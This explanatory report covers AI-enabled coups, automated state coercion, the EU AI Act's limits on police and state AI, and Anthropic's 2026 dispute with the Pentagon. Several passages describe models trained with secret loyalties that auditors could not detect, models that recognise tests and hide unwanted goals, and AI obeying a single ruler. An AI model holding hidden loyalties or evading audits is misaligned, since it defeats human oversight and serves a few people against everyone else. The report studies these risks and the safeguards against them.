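ICE agents were to visit homes in nine states before the midterms and question people about their voter status. In an October court case, a California judge blocked the visits because the government had relied on flawed citizenship data that led it to target US citizens (Briseño, 2026, *Judge Halts DHS Voter Probes Over Flawed Citizenship Data*).

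## The argument that AI could make human cooperation unnecessary

ICE bought software that finds people, but it still hired thousands of employees. Some researchers think governments will eventually need far fewer people for such work, or none. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the fullest case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, an AI strategy research institute. They argue that sufficiently advanced AI could do the work of officials and soldiers, so one person or a small group could take over a country, even an established democracy, with hardly any human supporters.

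A coup is different from mass harm. Some coups kill nobody, and an elected government ran Robodebt. But a ruler who could take power without human help could also use it without human help. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that such a ruler could then replace even his closest allies with AI, and that this could lead to atrocities.

### The premises

The argument assumes AI that is better than the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, public administration and other skills that matter for political control. It also assumes robots that can fully replace soldiers and manual workers. "AI-Enabled Coups", a paper published in April 2025, said that AI was still far from this, but that many researchers and executives thought it plausible within five or ten years. The paper estimated that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or even billions of copies of such a system, if the system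 used computing power as efficiently as a human brain. It also cited a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below $1.

A large AI workforce helps a ruler only if it obeys him. Leaders have to earn and keep a soldier's loyalty, but developers could train an AI system to put one person's orders first. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that this is unlikely by default because many people will want military and government AI to follow the law. It warns that leaders may use their existing authority to demand obedience, especially in a war, when there is little time for checks. A developer might also train a system to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. Davidson said in an August 2025 AXRP interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*,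 that current US law might allow the military to program robots simply to obey the president.

Hidden loyalties are a separate danger. A model could appear to serve a ministry while working for someone else, most likely an executive at the company that built it. If AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, few people would be able to notice.

The last premise is that a few people could gain exclusive access to the strongest models. Rising costs could reduce the number of leading AI companies. Within each company, fewer employees would need access once AI did the research. Outsiders with weaker models would then struggle to detect a hidden loyalty or judge what the leading company could do.

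A government that already controls the police and the army could carry out mass harm with capable AI systems that obey it openly. Systems with hidden loyalties matter more to someone who does not yet control the state.

### The check that even dictators face

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar start from the same observation as Gene Sharp, that even dictators depend on other people. Davidson told AXRP that leaders who want more power have to offer an ideology or justification that people can rally behind, which limits how openly they can act. Leaders who relied on obedient software instead would not have to offer one.

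Davidson also gave the example of Ghana, where a military government became so unpopular across society that it eventually returned power to a more democratic one. It could force people to accept its rule, but it needed their help to run the country. If AI could run the offices and factories, a general strike would put much less pressure on such a government.

AI could also strengthen a government whose staff are already willing to cooperate. Forethought points out that governments often have legal powers they rarely use because they lack the staff. Cheap AI labour would let them use those powers fully, or selectively against their opponents. A shortage of officers limited Australia's welfare agency in the same way before Robodebt.

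Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026 that his main fear about autonomous weapons is having too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He writes that autocracies are limited today because they need humans to carry out orders, and humans often have limits to how inhumane they will be.

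The history of mass killing suggests those limits are looser than he implies. At Józefów, most of the men took part although they could have refused. But people who carry out orders differ in how hard they try, as local police in the occupied Netherlands seem to have. Identical, obedient machines would remove this variation and the chance that someone warns the victims.

### Office work in late 2026

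AI has replaced more human work inside the companies that make it than anywhere else. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a November study from the safety group Apollo Research, collects what those companies have disclosed. Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. Its model Claude writes more than 90% of the code the company adopts. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday.

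People also check very little of this activity. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people therefore review at most about one transcript in a million. Senior staff still set the overall direction and decide whether to train or release a model.

The companies have automated execution first and review second, and have kept the most important decisions for people. A ministry that followed the same order would first remove the clerks and reviewers who might object to a policy, and keep the leaders who ordered it. It would also face similar pressure to keep automating. Anthropic reports that Claude spends around 80% of its working sessions waiting for human input, so the people who remain slow the work, and managers have a reason to remove them.

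AI companies are unusually easy to automate because their work already happens on computers, agents can often test code by running it, and the staff are enthusiastic about the technology. A government office may have incompatible databases and paper files, which would make automation harder. But matching records, compiling lists and writing letters are much closer to what AI agents already do than making an arrest is. The first premise is therefore largely plausible for the clerical part of a state project, though no government has published evidence of using AI agents to run that part.

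### Arrest, detention and armed force

Physical coercion still depends on people, and police robots have mostly been tools for officers. In 2016, Dallas police killed a gunman with explosives carried by a robot that officers controlled remotely. In 2023, New York police tested a patrol robot in the Times Square subway station and assigned officers to accompany it, which added to their work. The robot could record video but could not arrest anyone.

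Weapons are closer to autonomy. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that the drones in Russia's war with Ukraine were not yet fully autonomous. Two months later, the trade site DroneXL (2026) still described AI control of whole swarms as something that might become operational. Neither source shows a force that can do without soldiers, but these are not thorough surveys, and armies keep their best systems secret.

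The number of people a state needs could fall sharply well before weapons become fully autonomous. If each drone needs its own operator, flying 10,000 drones at once takes 10,000 people. If one person can supervise 100 drones, it takes only 100 people. Those 100 can still refuse, but a government could choose them much more carefully than it could choose 10,000.

Killing is also easier to automate than detention. A drone can kill someone without touching them, whereas an arrest may involve searching a house, restraining a person and driving them to a cell. Guards then have to feed and watch that person for months. A government with many armed drones and few loyal police might find killing easier than imprisonment. Automation could therefore change the kind of harm a government chooses as well as the number of people it needs.

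### Hidden loyalties and exclusive access so far

Researchers have already built simple versions of models with hidden loyalties. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (2026) describes an experiment in which Lamerton and Roger trained versions of Qwen, a freely available Chinese model, to favour a particular person or organisation under specific conditions. Auditors who could only question the models could not tell them from ordinary ones, even when they knew roughly what kind of loyalty to look for. Policy Gradients describes an earlier test in which auditors found a planted goal only when they had access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its training data, which most outside auditors don't get.

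Researchers planted these narrow loyalties on purpose. Lasting, flexible loyalty to a secret master is harder to achieve. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) judge that current models lack the intelligence, situational awareness and independence for it, but may soon have them. That judgement may already be out of date. Pistillo and colleagues report that models are getting better at recognising tests and hiding unwanted goals, and that standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones trained to misbehave.

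A real product has also shown undisclosed deference to one person. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's opinions before answering some political questions. The company said this was unintended. Users noticed because the searches were visible, so the case is poor evidence about deliberately hidden loyalties.

Some people get access to the strongest models long before others. In 2026 Anthropic held back its Mythos model from general release because it was so good at finding security flaws. It first gave access to selected organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair their systems. This reduced the danger from attackers, but it also let one company decide who could use a powerful tool and who could defend against it. Other companies were also building frontier models, so nobody had a lasting monopoly,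 which would be the most dangerous situation according to the argument.

### Perfect enforcement and civil disobedience

Even a government that never uses armed robots could become much harder to resist if AI caught every breach of the law. Governments today detect and punish only some offences because officials have limited time and attention. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) argues that AI agents could make enforcement nearly complete. He fears that people would no longer be able to resist unjust laws through civil disobedience, and that those who challenge a law in court might be punished before a judge could hear them.

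However, detecting an offence is only part of enforcing the law. People who practise civil disobedience often break a law openly and accept arrest, so better detection alone would not stop them. Their protest works partly because arresting and jailing large numbers of people is expensive and looks bad. Suppose 10,000 people refuse to carry an identity card. If police caught 1% of them, they would make 100 arrests. If software identified all 10,000, the government would need 100 times as much jail space to jail them all.

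That obstacle disappears if the punishment is also automated. A government could fine all 10,000 people by deducting money from their wages or benefits, much as Australia did under Robodebt. It could also prevent the protest by restricting travel, as officials in Henan reportedly did when they turned bank customers' health codes red. Kolt's concern is therefore more immediate for fines, payments and travel than for imprisonment.

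Complete detection would be worst for people who resist in secret. Dutch families who hid Jews, and the forgers who supplied papers, depended on the police not finding them. Those who were caught could be deported or killed, and no court was likely to help them.

### Objections and replies

A common objection is that rivals and citizens will also have AI. Amodei accepts that defences are possible, but only for people with comparably powerful AI, and he worries that a leader who uses AI to build better AI could gain too large a lead. He adds that a balance of power between countries would not protect people from their own governments. Citizens with good AI could still do a lot against clerical harm. A Robodebt recipient, for example, could have used it to recalculate her debt and draft an appeal. But AI would be far less useful against armed police or drones coming to take someone away.

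Machines also need repair, fuel, electricity and spare parts. The US Air Force said in 2011 that keeping one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours took at least 168 people. Small drones need far fewer, but someone still has to make and charge them. Forethought replies that AI and robots could eventually do this work too. The argument then depends on robots that can do most industrial jobs, which is a much bigger requirement than replacing soldiers.

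But mechanics may go along with mass harm even when the state cannot carry it out without them. Railway workers in the Netherlands kept running the trains that took Jews to the camps. Mechanics who repair drones at a depot may not know what the drones are for, and can more easily tell themselves that they are not responsible. Foreign suppliers may be a stronger constraint, because a ruler cannot order them to cooperate. Amodei calls chips and chip-making equipment the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI and wants democracies to withhold them from the Chinese government.

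Rulers would also come to depend on AI developers. Thousands of clerks might be easier to replace than the one company whose model runs a ministry. But a company can object only to uses it knows about, and Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that government contracts often forbid suppliers to keep any data, which leaves them badly placed to police how officials use their models. Microsoft had a similar problem with the Israeli army's recordings. This dependence also shifts power from many officials to a few executives, whom a government can pressure or bribe and who may have ambitions of their own. Amodei himself lists AI companies among the possible threats.

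Automated forces may also malfunction, or an enemy may hack them. A cautious ruler would hesitate to hand the army to systems whose loyalty nobody can verify, and developers admit that they can't yet guarantee how their models will behave. Forethought sees this weakness as another danger, because whoever takes control of the machines also controls the force. Unreliability also doesn't protect the victims. Xinjiang's platform flagged people who had moved away or died, and the detentions continued. Faults are a greater threat to a ruler who needs every machine to obey him than to one who cares little about whom the machines harm.

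The hardest point to answer is that a ruler may need to automate only part of the work. Suppose one police officer in ten would carry out any order, which is 2,000 in a force of 20,000. A project that needs 10,000 officers must rely on 8,000 who might refuse. If automation cuts the requirement to 2,000, the ruler could staff the project entirely with officers who would obey. He would have to identify them, but his records and surveillance could help. Partial automation can therefore reduce the risk of refusal by more than it reduces the staff. It would make less difference in a force like Battalion 101, where most of the men were already willing to kill.

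Other critics doubt the motives behind these warnings. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun accuses Anthropic of exaggerating dangers to win rules that would hurt its competitors, and that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has accused the company of fearmongering. Anthropic does have a commercial interest in regulation. But the argument about human cooperation does not depend on Amodei's honesty, and some of his proposals would restrict what his company can sell to governments.

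### The proposed safeguards

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose rules for using AI, technical measures to enforce them, and ways to keep power spread among many people. The table lists their main recommendations.

| Safeguard | What it would require | Main danger it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on use | AI refuses to break the law, bypass security or plant hidden loyalties, and government AI serves no party | AI that obeys a few leaders |
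| Divided command | No single person can direct enough military AI to stage a coup | AI that obeys a few leaders |
| Audits | Independent auditors examine the model, its training data and, ideally, the code that produced it | Hidden loyalties |
| Security against insiders | Several people approve access and changes, even for senior executives | Hidden loyalties |
| Several suppliers | Armies use AI from independent developers | Hidden loyalties |
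| Shared access | Employees, auditors and legislators can use strong models, as can the public where that is safe | Exclusive access |

Developers have made the most progress on written rules. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic's document, called Claude's constitution, forbids the model to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate power. However, Kolt points out that obeying the law is not among the constitution's absolute rules. An absolute rule to obey the law would have drawbacks, because governments can make mass harm legal. For example, a model that followed the law in the occupied Netherlands might well have processed the registration forms.

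Independent audits are much less developed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the leading companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack genuinely independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. Banerjee and Aarne consider all the main defences against tampering, including security and model audits, significantly underdeveloped. Stricter testing laws might not fill the gap. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei says Anthropic wants mandatory outside tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, but he does not list tests for loyalty to a particular leader.

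California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make developers more open about their safety procedures. Companies still decide how much to reveal about the work they have handed to AI, and Pistillo and colleagues found that each uses its own measures to report this. Anthropic's early release of Mythos to selected defenders resembles what Forethought recommended for models with dangerous hacking skills, except that legislators and the public had no say in who received it.

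The Pentagon buys AI models from several companies, but this gives limited protection if one firm supplies the system that connects them. Palantir, for example, supplies both Maven and ImmigrationOS. In 2026, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* still recommended that governments buy from several suppliers and get their testing tools from someone other than the supplier being tested.

Divided command would do most to preserve the need for cooperation. Forethought suggests that junior officers could each control a small group of weapons. If 50 officers each controlled 20 drones, a general who wanted to use all 1,000 would need all 50 to agree. Amodei suggests considering whether a court or legal panel should be able to switch off autonomous weapons, and whether the United States should ban their use at home, including by police. The current Pentagon directive on these weapons requires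 only "appropriate" human judgment.

That rule would deliberately restore the dependence on other people that armies have now because they cannot fight without soldiers. But the rule would be easier to abolish than the need for soldiers. A general who could dismiss the 50 officers, or reassign their drones to more willing ones, would soon have his 1,000 drones. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar acknowledge that a powerful leader could remove many of their safeguards, but they hope that other powerful people would resist and that someone who never sees an easy opportunity may never try. A judge with an off switch would be harder to get around than a junior officer, if the general could not replace the judge too.

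## The European Union's AI Act and its rules on state use

A law that requires police to ask a judge, or to have a second person confirm a match, keeps a state dependent on people even when software could do the work alone. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, contains several such rules. The Act bans a few uses of AI. It classes others as "high-risk", including much of what police, border guards and benefits offices do with AI, and permits them only if agencies and their suppliers follow set procedures.

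### The bans that bind states

Article 5 lists the banned uses. The bans cover public offices that use a forbidden system as well as companies that sell one, as Gazeta Prawna's *Tych systemów AI nie wolno już używać. Firmy i urzędy muszą uważać* explains. One ban covers social scoring, which means rating people over time by their behaviour or personal traits. It applies if the score leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from. For example, a city could not use a score built from parking fines to refuse someone a nursery place. The ban restricts one harmful result of linking records, but not the linking itself.

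Another ban covers software that predicts whether a particular person will commit a crime, but only if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits. WilmerHale's *Prohibited AI Practices* (2024) notes that police may still use AI to support a human assessment based on verifiable facts directly linked to a crime. An officer who has one such fact may therefore be able to use much the same prediction. The ban also concerns only criminal offences, whereas officials in Xinjiang sent most of the people their platform flagged to camps without charging them with a crime.

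Article 5 also forbids building face databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or security cameras. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* reproduces a further ban on systems that infer someone's race, religion or political opinions from biometric data such as a face. This ban has an exception for sorting biometric data in law enforcement.

### Permission for live facial recognition

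The police may use live facial recognition in public places for only three purposes. They may use it to look for missing people and particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and to prevent a terrorist attack or a specific and imminent threat to life. They may also use it to search for suspects in certain serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

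Even then, the country must first have passed a law that allows such searches. *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (AGORA, 2024) also requires the police to assess the effects on people's rights and register the system. A judge or an independent administrative authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency, the police can start at once and apply for approval within 24 hours, but if the judge or authority refuses, they must stop and delete the results. The police may not base a decision that harms someone legally on the software's output alone.

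Each country must pass a national law to allow live recognition, so it can choose how much to permit within these limits. Italy allowed it in 2026. According to Biometric Update's *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition*, the Italian decree restricts its use to preventing specific threats and finding missing people, and requires police to build a separate database for each event and later delete it.

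### Human oversight and the two-person rule

Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, ignore or reverse its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias (European Commission, *Article 14*).

Like the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, Article 14 does not specify how long a review must take or what evidence the reviewer must see. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation? (2025)* points out that there is no clear standard yet for when oversight is "effective". An agency could give its reviewers a stop button, a training course and 20 seconds per case, about the time one Israeli officer said he spent on each name. It would be hard to tell from Article 14 alone whether that was enough.

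The rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, is more exact. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. If each reviewer catches half of the false matches, two who judge independently will together catch three quarters, but two who trust the machine for the same reasons may catch little more than half. The Act's recitals, which explain its articles, allow one of the two to be the person operating the system.

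Police, migration, border and asylum authorities do not have to follow the two-person rule if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. These are the authorities most likely to detain or deport someone because of a match. Two people remain the default, and a government needs a legal basis to drop the second, but a government with a secure majority can pass a law quickly. The police could then face a looser rule than a football stadium does.

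### Assessments and registration

Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use most kinds of high-risk AI. A public body must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups this could affect and what harm it might do them. It must also explain who will oversee the system and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

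The agency sends the results of its assessment to a national supervisor but does not need the supervisor's approval. An agency determined to use a system can therefore write a favourable assessment and go ahead. The duty is still useful because officials have to record the risks in writing, and a court or a journalist may later find that record.

Public authorities must also register their use of high-risk systems in an EU database. Entries for police, migration and border systems go into a closed section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see, so people flagged by such a system cannot look it up. A supplier can also decide that a product in a high-risk field poses no significant risk, unless the product profiles people. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, simplified the registration of such products, but suppliers must still document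 their reasoning and show it to authorities on request.

### What the Act leaves out

The Act does not apply to AI that a state uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover a European army that bought Lavender or Maven to choose targets. The national security exclusion is more worrying at home, because a government can describe protesters or a minority as a threat to national security.

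The Act also leaves out much simple software. Its recitals, in EU Monitor's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), exclude systems that only carry out rules written by people. That would probably exclude Robodebt and some of the simple rules in Xinjiang's platform. The Dutch software that scored childcare claims for risk would more likely have counted as high-risk. EU data protection law partly fills this gap by restricting fully automated decisions, whatever kind of software makes them.

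The Act's limits on state use also vary by country. According to Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, the bans on police use of crime prediction and remote identification rest on the EU's power over data protection rather than its power over the internal market. Because of older treaty opt-outs, these bans do not bind Denmark and bind Ireland only in part. Each member state decides how far its supervisors can fine its own public bodies.

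The supervisors are supposed to be independent, but they are national bodies, and a government that controls their appointments and budgets can weaken them. Sánchez Solís (2026), in *La UE alerta de la poca transparencia y regulación*, reports that the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights studied biometric identification in seven member states and found that some still lacked the necessary rules and supervisors. The agency also had trouble finding out which techniques the police were using.

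The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has an AI convention that extends beyond the EU but requires less than the AI Act. By June 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, including Canada, Japan and Israel. It requires governments to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it has no list of banned systems like the one in Article 5 and no two-person rule. It also exempts national defence and lets countries exclude national security. To enter into force, it needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members. The EU ratified it in May 2026, but the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* showed no date of entry into force at the end of June.

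### Delays and early enforcement

The EU postponed most of the high-risk rules in 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The bans stayed in force.

| Duty | Original date | Date after the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on social scoring, some crime prediction and most live facial recognition by police | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| New ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or of children | None | 2 December 2026 |
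| Human oversight, the two-person rule and rights assessments for police, migration and benefits systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment did not postpone the article on registration, but it did postpone the definition of a high-risk system, on which the duty to register depends. In practice, most registration will therefore also have to wait until December 2027. The 2024 text gives public authorities until August 2030 to comply for systems they already have. The deadline for AI in the EU's own large migration and border databases is the end of 2030.

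EU-level enforcement has focused on companies. In July 2026 the Commission added 38 people to its AI Office to monitor developers such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EU to Crack Down on AI Deepfakes, Illicit Imagery and Hacking* (2026). National authorities are mainly responsible for supervising the police.

In August 2025, Czech police had to switch off the live facial recognition system they had run at Prague's airport since 2018. EDRi's *Czech police forced to turn off facial recognition cameras* credits the AI Act, while Biometric Update's *Czechia turns off Prague airport facial recognition system amid legal violations* emphasizes the Czech data protection authority's finding that the cameras broke data protection law. The AI Act's new ban may have given that older law more force. Either way, the shutdown followed years of pressure from a Czech campaign group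 and needed a regulator willing to find against the police.

### Hungary's law against Pride marchers

In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law in a single day that banned Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify attendees. Until then, police could use the technology only for petty offences punishable by detention. Civic Space Watch's *HUNGARY* reports that the new law extended its use to every petty offence, including jaywalking. Marchers risked a fine of up to €500, which the tax office could collect like a tax. The state could thus identify and fine marchers without police having to stop anyone in the street.

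Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, told Euronews (2025) that the plan was illegal. If the police scanned the crowd live, he was clearly right, because attending a banned march is not one of the serious crimes for which Article 5 allows live scanning. But Article 5 does not ban police from filming a march and identifying the faces later, which the Act treats as high-risk. The Act will require a judge or another authority to approve many such searches and will forbid untargeted ones with no link to a crime, but these rules do not apply until December 2027.

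*Hungary's new biometric surveillance laws violate the AI Act*, an analysis by the Hungarian civil liberties group HCLU, argues that the system counts as live because police can send fresh images straight to the state forensic institute, whose software identifies people automatically. The Act's definition partly supports this reading, since it treats identification after a short delay as live so that police cannot evade the ban by waiting a few minutes. It makes little difference to a marcher whether police identify her during the march or that evening. Chloé Berthélémy of the digital rights network EDRi told TechRadar, in *The end of anonymous protest*, that the distinction between live and later identification is largely procedural.

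The Commission said in 2025 that it would examine Hungary's law and that its answer depended on whether police used facial recognition live or afterwards, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*. More than 40 organisations urged the Commission to investigate. In 2026 it was still assessing Hungary's reply, according to TrueQueer, a small news site. *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary*, by ECNL, a group that supports civil society organisations, says that police use of the technology remained unchallenged a year after the law passed.

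Hungarian courts also had limited success. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026: Hungary* (2026) describes how police banned one LGBT event three times in June 2025, although its organisers had won two appeals to the Supreme Court. Budapest's mayor then declared Pride a municipal event to get round the law. Police banned it anyway, and hundreds of thousands of people marched. ECNL reports that observers saw facial recognition vans at the march, which suggests that police were ready to identify marchers but does not show how many they identified. The authorities later announced that they would not fine participants, but they opened a criminal investigation into the mayor.

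The size of the crowd and the mayor's defiance probably protected the marchers more than the AI Act did. The later changes did not come from the Act either. In April 2026 voters removed Viktor Orbán's government, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled against the 2021 law that the Pride ban relied on, almost five years after parliament passed it. Police authorised Pride that summer. In October the new parliament repealed the 2021 law's restrictions on LGBTQ content, but Metro Weekly's *Hungary Removes Anti-LGBTQ Provisions From Orbán-Era Law* (2026) reports warnings that other provisions used to ban Pride remained.

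### The cost to ordinary policing

Review by a judge or a second reviewer takes time, and an hour spent on paperwork could matter a great deal when police are looking for an abducted child. The EU's rights agency accepts that remote identification helps to fight crime and find missing people, and that some operations need secrecy. RAND Europe, a research institute, says biometrics can speed up identity checks, reduce fraud and leave records that auditors can follow, according to Biometric Update's *RAND warns security biometrics, digital ID can become tools for targeting*.

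The Act allows for this with its 24-hour rule for emergencies, and the two-person check adds little work to a narrow search. If each reviewer needs a minute to compare two faces, the check takes two minutes of work per possible match. For 200,000 marchers, it would take about 6,700 hours, or roughly four years of one person's working time. The check therefore adds the most work when a state wants to identify people in bulk. But 50 officers could finish those checks in under four weeks, so the requirement would delay a determined government without stopping it. The government could also exempt its police from the requirement altogether.

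Unchecked use may also discourage people from protesting. The rights agency surveyed about 1,000 people at events and in public places, and 29% said that knowing the police were using such systems might make them stay away from a demonstration. The sample was not representative, and people do not always do what they say they will in surveys. Still, a government may be able to reduce the size of protests without identifying anyone if enough people believe that the cameras can identify them.

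## Anthropic's refusal of Pentagon terms

The EU's AI Act does not cover military AI, and the Pentagon's own rules leave much to commanders' judgment. A company that sells AI to a military can still set limits in its contract. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then excluded Claude from its systems and from its contractors' military work, and turned to Anthropic's rivals.

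### From contract to exclusion

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and Google, OpenAI and xAI won agreements of the same size that summer. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the best account of what followed and sets out facts that neither side disputed. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but had always ruled out the two uses that later caused the dispute. The Pentagon cleared the company for top-secret work with those limits in place, after 18 months of vetting.

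In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its usage limits and accept an any-lawful-use clause, which lets a government use a supplier's AI for any legal purpose. Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put such a clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label normally reserved for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Lin later observed that these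 threats treated the company as both essential and a danger to national security.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to impose that ban on contractors. In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws.

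### What a lawful use could include

According to the radio station WFMD, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he described as illegal. But American law has no general ban on mass surveillance, so a clause allowing any lawful use would not forbid all of it. The law restricts particular ways of getting information, and restricts buying it much less than seizing it.

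Phone apps record where people go, and data brokers sell the records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's past locations from a phone company. Some federal agencies have concluded that the ruling does not cover data they can buy. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it bought phone location data, including data from inside the United States, and that it did not think it needed a warrant.

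The records usually identify a device, not a person. An analyst can often work out who owns a phone from where it spends its nights and working days, and can then see which clinic, church or protest the owner visited. If this took an hour per phone, a million phones would keep more than 550 people busy for a year. Few agencies would assign that many people to investigate phone owners they had no reason to suspect. If AI could do the same work for 10 cents a phone, all million would cost $100,000 (the hour and the 10 cents are both illustrative). Buying the records would be as lawful as before, but the shortage of analysts would no longer protect the phones' owners.

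Anthropic made a similar argument in the negotiations. It told the Pentagon that AI changes what is possible with surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address". It also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. It objected to autonomous weapons on more technical grounds, because it believed Claude was not yet reliable enough to use in them.

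The last known disagreement was about a few words. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its designation, the Pentagon's negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, told Amodei they were "very close" to a deal in an email reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic vs. DoW #6*. Michael had agreed to remove the word "unlawful" from a section on bulk collection, presumably because a ban on unlawful collection would still have allowed lawful collection. He still wanted to replace "only as permitted under" with "in accordance with". The difference probably matters most where no law covers what an agency is doing. The first wording requires the agency to find a law that allows the activity, while the second may only require it to avoid breaking the law.

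### Who should decide

The democratic case for the Pentagon's position is strong because voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defense secretary, but neither can dismiss Amodei. A company might also refuse for bad reasons, such as pleasing a foreign customer. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that commanders cannot be sure a tool will work when they need it if its supplier keeps control over its lawful military uses. Thayer was writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda.

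Anthropic accepted much of this. Amodei said publicly the Pentagon makes military decisions and private companies do not, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. A company that declines to sell a product for one purpose does not control policy as long as the government can buy elsewhere. But according to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to phone them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. That would have given the company a say in operations, but Lin found no evidence that it had sought any such role apart from the usage limits themselves.

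The democratic argument is weaker when the law doesn't yet cover what a new technology can do. Congress has an electoral mandate too, and an any-lawful-use clause lets the Pentagon act before Congress has considered whether it should. Voters can't easily correct the result either, because they may never hear about a classified programme.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic went to court on 9 March. It had to bring two cases, because Congress requires companies to go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, to challenge exclusions under one of the laws.

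| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
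| Result | A permanent injunction against the designation | The exclusion stays in force |

Lin ruled that section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage and does not cover a company that openly insists on contract terms. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo by Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the same time. He warned in the memo that the company could disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence that it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, and that it cannot change a model or switch it off once the Pentagon has installed it. The government did not rebut this evidence. It then argued that Anthropic might poison a future version, but Lin noted that many other software suppliers could do the same.

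Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance", and Michael's memo cited its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as part of the risk. The ruling protects a company from punishment for refusing, but it does not require the government to accept the company's terms, and Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

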